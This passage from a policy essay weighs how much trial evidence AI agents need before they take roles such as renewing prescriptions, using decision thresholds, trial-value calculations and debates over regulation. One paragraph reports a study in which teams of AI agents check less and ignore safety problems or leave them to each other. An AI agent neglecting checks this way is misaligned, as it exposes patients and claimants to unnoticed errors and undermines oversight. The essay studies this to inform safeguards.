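| Use in another state | Advance approval again, and a check that pharmacy records and access to doctors are similar |

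These rules work only if the state knows when something has changed. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted developers to keep versions fixed during a study and label them clearly. Utah could put both conditions in its contract and rerun a few hundred old requests every week to look for unannounced changes.

Other states could pool what they learn in a living systematic review, which reviewers update whenever relevant evidence appears, though this would still depend on someone running the trials. If every trial recorded the model version, reviewers could see whether the benefit was growing, shrinking or steady from one generation to the next. They could rate evidence from old versions as less certain, as they already do for indirect evidence under GRADE, without discarding the old trials. Consistent results across five models would be a much better reason to trust a sixth model than five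 trials of the same model.

### From one agent to a team

A company may also replace a single agent with several that share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that teams of agents could behave less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents checked less and more often ignored problems or left them to others. Making one agent responsible for safety helped, but having the agents criticise each other's work did not reliably do so.

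Suppose, with invented figures, that a prescription agent misses 5% of dangerous requests, and the company adds a second agent to check it. If each missed 5% independently, 0.25% of dangerous requests would get past both. But if the first agent misses 20% once the second is checking it, and the second misses 30% of those, 6% will get through (0.20 × 0.30), more than when the first agent worked alone. Utah should therefore treat an added agent like a new model, even if the original agent has passed its trial and nobody has changed it.

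## How strict the standard should be

The right amount of evidence depends on how much good or harm an agent might do, and on what the organisation could still learn before it has to decide. An organisation that followed all the advice so far would run a new trial for every major version of its agent, keep a permanent control group and pay physicians to review thousands of cases. This would be excessive for an agent that reminds people to return library books.

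### The simplest threshold

Suppose an office has to decide today, with no second chance, whether to deploy an agent. The agent has a probability *p* of doing good worth B, and otherwise it does harm worth H. On average, deploying it does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as:

p > H / (B + H)

| Size of the harm compared with the benefit | How sure the office should be that the agent helps |
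|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

Criminal law has a similar ratio. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if it is more than 91% sure.

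Under the same formula, an agent that acts alone needs more evidence than one whose actions require approval. Suppose the harm would be four times the benefit, which puts the threshold at 80%. If a member of staff approves each action in advance and prevents nine-tenths of the harm, H falls from 4B to 0.4B and the threshold falls to 29%. An organisation can therefore reasonably use an agent with advance approval on evidence too weak to justify letting it act alone, provided the approver actually reads the cases.

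Being 80% sure is not the same as having a statistically significant result. In the earlier calculation from crime prevention studies, one favourable before-and-after study raised the chance that a programme works from 37% to only 50%. The formula also adds up benefits and harms that may fall on different people. If an agent saves a benefits office money but leaves some claimants unable to pay their rent, the office should not set H alone.

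### What waiting is worth

An office can usually learn more about an agent before deploying it. Suppose an agent is worth 100 a month if it works and does 150 of harm a month if it doesn't, and the office expects to use it for 36 months. By the formula above, the office should deploy the agent if it is more than 60% sure that the agent works (150/250).

If it deploys to everyone and never checks, the average total is:

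36 × (100p − 150(1 − p)) = 9,000p − 5,400

The office could instead spend six months on a small trial that always gives the right answer, and deploy only if the agent works. That leaves 30 months of benefit:

30 × 100p = 3,000p

The trial is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.9. An office that is 70% sure has passed the 60% threshold, but waiting would still raise its average total from 900 to 2,100. On average, waiting loses 420 in benefit and avoids 1,620 in harm.

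It could do better still by deploying straight away with a comparison group, then stopping after six months if the agent proves harmful:

3,600p − 900(1 − p)

| How sure the office is | Deploy and never check | Trial first | Deploy with a comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −900 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| 70% | 900 | 2,100 | 2,250 |
| 90% | 2,700 | 2,700 | 3,150 |

At 50% the small trial is better, because a wide deployment would do more harm than good on average in its first six months. So in this example the 60% threshold determines how many people should get the agent during the trial, not whether to run one.

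The total of 2,250 depends on the harm ending when the agent stops. Suppose instead that the agent wrongly evicts families, who keep suffering at the same rate for the other 30 months. Stopping the agent then doesn't reduce the harm, and the total falls to 900, the same as never checking. The small trial becomes the better choice once the harm that continues after the agent stops exceeds 500, or a little over three months' worth.

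The office also needs a real comparison group, or it may not notice if the agent is harmful. If it caught only half of harmful agents, the total would be 1,575. It would have to catch about 89% to match the 2,100 from the small trial, and a pilot that counts complaints is unlikely to do that. A comparison group would reduce the total only slightly, from 2,250 to 2,175, even if staff kept half of all cases for those six months.

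Real trials sometimes give wrong results, so these figures overstate their value. If the small trial missed 20% of good agents and passed 2.5% of harmful ones, its total would be about 1,650 instead of 2,100, which is still well above 900. A trial is also worth less if the agent will soon be obsolete. If the agent will be used for 12 months instead of 36, an office should skip the trial once it is 75% sure the agent is good, rather than 90%.

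### Where people set the bar

Some researchers want randomised trials to be the default. Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Stevenson about criminal justice, argues that a trial has to be narrow to establish cause and effect, but that its result can still be useful on a larger scale. The essay places the burden of proof about harm on whoever proposes a policy that could do harm, unless its safety is a near-scientific certainty. The best argument for this position is that weak studies have so often missed programmes that backfired. But near-certainty is too strict as a general rule, because by the formula above, an office needs to be 99% sure only when the harm would be 99 times the benefit. The essay also accepts that some policies, such as a state's minimum driving age, are impossible to randomise.

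A second approach relies on a safety case and monitoring. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, recently proposed something like it for the most capable models. They said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to progress past each capability threshold (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). In health care, participants at a November 2025 workshop held by PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, discussed approving the principle behind a product instead of a particular version. A company would show once that its method of adjusting doses is safe, and could then update the underlying model without applying again.

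This approach can cover harms too rare for a trial to detect and keep up with frequent updates, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits. Approving a method once makes sense only for something like a fixed dosing formula, not for a language model that makes the judgement itself.

OpenAI is also the best-known advocate of deploying and then correcting. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has worked out, and promises to "learn quickly and course-correct". Some effects appear only in real use, so waiting for complete evidence could mean waiting forever. The calculation above supports this view when the harm is reversible and there is a comparison group. Altman's example is OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, which turned out to be misplaced. This is less convincing, because one release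 that went well is weak evidence about the next, and a company can't take back weights it has published. Altman also says that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in, which is close to asking for evidence first.

Participants in the PHTI workshop mostly favoured a standard that rises with clinical risk. A tool that only assists a clinician might need a review of past cases, while one that starts treatment on its own might need close monitoring of new patients, with minimum safety levels. They also wanted tools compared with the care patients actually get, since only about half receive what the guidelines recommend. The threshold formula supports a standard that varies with risk, because severity and autonomy raise H and the waiting calculation adds a penalty for irreversible harm. But somebody has to decide which tier each agent belongs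 in, and suppliers will argue for the lower ones.

Some participants thought poorer health systems might accept weaker evidence where the alternative to an agent is much worse. They are partly right, because an agent that replaces nothing has a larger B. But a poor clinic also has fewer staff to notice problems, so it may need more monitoring than a rich hospital.

### Evidence for rules and evidence for deployment

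A related dispute concerns how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt policies that commit them heavily. The concern is reasonable, since a bad law can be as hard to undo as a bad deployment. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard for regulation makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Calls for more research can also be used to try to delay regulation, as they were by tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 co-authors had business affiliations the article did not disclose.

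Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments and incident reports.

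The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. A duty to measure outcomes against a comparison group is a process rule, and weak evidence about AI agents is a good reason to adopt it now. A permanent ban on agents in a particular job is a substantive rule and should require more evidence. A company applies a double standard if it demands proof of harm before it accepts a rule but deploys its agent without proof of benefit.

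### Testing by outsiders

In November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed laws for the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, including outside testing and auditing, and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or organisations they license would test each model, and the government could block its release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined procedure would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution because a single careless company could put everyone at risk.

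Massachusetts may become the first US state to require independent tests of the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate has passed the requirement, but the bill was still stuck in negotiations in early December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

These proposals would improve evidence about catastrophic danger. Amodei's tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Like the developers' own safety tests, they can't replace a test of the agent in its job. But licensed testers and a defined procedure for blocking a release would be just as useful for consequential roles.

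### Objections to requiring trials

**If an agent works, delaying it for a trial can cause suffering and deaths**, which is why the calculation above counts the lost months. This objection is strongest where people have no service at all, but there an organisation can start using the agent at once and choose by lottery who gets it first. Organisations also sometimes avoid trials for reasons other than delay. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025), Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce programmes on a large scale, with uncertain effects, than to phase them in so that researchers could study them, partly because politicians wanted to show that they could act.

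**Some things obviously work.** In 2003 the doctors Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock systematic review that found no randomised trials of parachutes. Parachutes don't need a trial because nearly everyone who jumps from a plane without one dies, nearly everyone with one lives, and the result comes within minutes. An agent's supplier can use this argument if outcomes with and without the agent differ as starkly. A hospital with no interpreter at night doesn't need a trial to learn that a translation agent lets patients describe their pain, but it would still have to test how often the agent gets a dose wrong. Most agents' effects are much harder to see. If 10% of the Utah agent's patients would go into hospital within a year without it, no doctor could tell from experience that the agent had raised this to 11%.

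In a satirical 2018 trial, Robert Yeh and colleagues randomly gave 23 people a parachute or an empty backpack and had them jump from an aircraft parked on the ground. The parachutes made no difference because nobody fell far enough to need one. Likewise, a trial that gives an agent only easy cases can't show how it will do on hard ones.

Staff often feel strongly that randomising people is unfair. In a trial of an exercise scheme in Wales, patients in the control group had to wait 12 months to join. *Health professionals’ perspectives on exercise referral and physical activity promotion* reports that some staff saw this as withholding a service from half their patients, and a few said they would not refer anyone until the trial was over. Others defended the trial, including a doctor who thought good evidence would help the scheme get funding.

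The usual answer is equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which option is better. If nobody knows whether the agent or the physician is safer, nobody is knowingly giving either group worse care. Equipoise doesn't require the odds to be exactly even, but enough evidence will end it, which is one reason trials have stopping rules. *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials* points out that doctors in a trial still use their judgement to decide, patient by patient, whether a promising but unproven treatment is worth offering.

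Organisations that skip a trial usually give everyone the untested agent, which exposes more people to it and teaches the organisation less. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, therefore argues that organisations able to randomise, such as health systems and governments, are often ethically obliged to do so.

The public may object to experiments. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes the main result of 16 studies by Meyer and colleagues, with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) found that this effect disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested once they corrected the statistics. Averages can mislead because, if 30% of people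 dislike A and a different 30% dislike B, 60% may dislike an experiment containing both, even though nobody objects to experiments as such.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues responded in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020) with five studies in which the same people rated every option. They found that some people do object to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the original effect but concluded from six variations that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli reject that conclusion in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023). Some people probably do dislike experiments in themselves, but how many depends heavily on the situation and the wording.

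Explaining the uncertainty may not persuade people to take part. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a US site about research within ordinary health care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking them to help find out. But in *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a trial when its description mentioned this uncertainty. Random assignment had no detectable effect on their willingness. Organisations should still explain the uncertainty, because it is real and people need to know about it to give informed consent.

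A trial can be unfair even when there is equipoise. The control group should get at least the service it would otherwise have had. People should know that an agent may handle their case, and wherever possible they should be able to ask for a person instead. This matters most for benefits and courts, where people can't take their case elsewhere. If the agent harms someone during the trial, the organisation should put it right without making them sue.

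**People in these roles are often untested too.** Managers never ran a trial of job interviews before using them, and few clinics have measured how often their physicians renew the wrong prescription. Participants at the PHTI workshop complained that people expect near perfection from self-driving cars, and said the fair test is whether they do better than human drivers. This is a good objection to an absolute standard, such as "no serious errors", but not to a trial with staff in the control arm, which tests both the agent and the staff. If the physicians do badly, the bar for the agent is lower. PHTI notes that only one in four US adults with high blood pressure has it under control, so an agent that manages the condition has plenty of room to show a benefit.

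There are also reasons to hold an agent to a higher standard than the service it would replace. An organisation knows roughly what goes wrong with its existing service, whereas an agent may fail in ways nobody has seen. An agent's faults can also affect every case at once. And once an organisation has dismissed its staff, it can't easily restore the old service.

### Who has to prove it, and who pays

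The organisation that wants to use the agent should bear the burden of proof. It should be able to require evidence from the developer in its contract, since the developer knows more about the model.

The rule also affects what organisations try to find out. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. An organisation that may keep its agent running until somebody else proves harm is safest if it doesn't measure harm at all. Requiring it to show benefit first gives it a reason to measure the agent's effects.

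The burden of proof can change over time. Once an agent has passed a good trial, anyone who wants to withdraw it permanently should also have to produce evidence, though a modest sign of harm should be enough to pause it. If nobody produces evidence, the existing service should continue, or the agent should work only with advance approval. Where no service exists, the default could be a limited rollout, with a waiting list as the comparison group.

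Trials cost less than this debate might suggest. The Utah test of serious errors would take about 2,070 hours of physicians' time. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is roughly $310,000, or 31 cents per prescription if the service renews a million. In the office example, where a trial raised the average total from 900 to 2,100, the trial would be worth running even if it cost as much as a full year of the agent's benefit.

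The company that profits from the agent should normally pay for its evaluation, but it should not choose the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks picked and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. A state could instead charge suppliers a fee and assign the evaluators. Such a fee could shut out small companies, so the state should share the cost when it wants the service for its own reasons, such as reaching rural patients. Other states can also learn from the result, which is a good argument for some federal money. A small hospital should be able to rely on other hospitals' trials if a cheaper check shows that its patients and procedures are similar.

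### Matching evidence to roles

The table below sets out the standards these arguments imply. No regulator has adopted it, and someone who weighs the harms differently would make some of the standards stricter or looser.

| Kind of role | Example | Minimum evidence before general use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts or advises, and staff can easily correct it | Drafting routine letters | Tests on the organisation's own past cases, and spot checks |
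| Acts alone, and errors are cheap to fix | Booking routine appointments | A comparison with staff during the rollout, randomised if possible, that measures the real outcome |
| A person approves each action, and errors can be serious | Proposing prescription renewals | A randomised comparison with staff working without the agent, and planted errors to check that approvers notice them |
| Acts alone, and errors are serious but reversible | Deciding small benefit claims, with quick back payment | A randomised trial with a strict margin for wrongful decisions, then a staged rollout that keeps a comparison group |
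| Acts alone, and errors are serious and irreversible | Renewing blood thinners | A randomised trial under close review, a second trial elsewhere, and a safety case for rare harms |
| Does a job that nobody does now | Phoning patients at a hospital that has no clerks for it | A rollout in random order, with hard limits on what the agent can do |

An agent in the last row still needs the stricter evidence if its errors could be serious and irreversible, because having no service can be safer than having a bad one. An agent also belongs in a different row if the people who approve its actions stop reading what they approve.

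One agent can belong in several rows. Utah's agent renews prescriptions for both hay fever tablets and blood thinners, and the state could let it renew the tablets without supervision years before the blood thinners. PHTI's participants disagreed about this kind of sequence, since the sickest patients often have the most to gain from a new service. Starting with the tablets is still sensible, because a mistake with them is unlikely to kill anyone. But the agent would need a separate trial before renewing blood thinners unsupervised.
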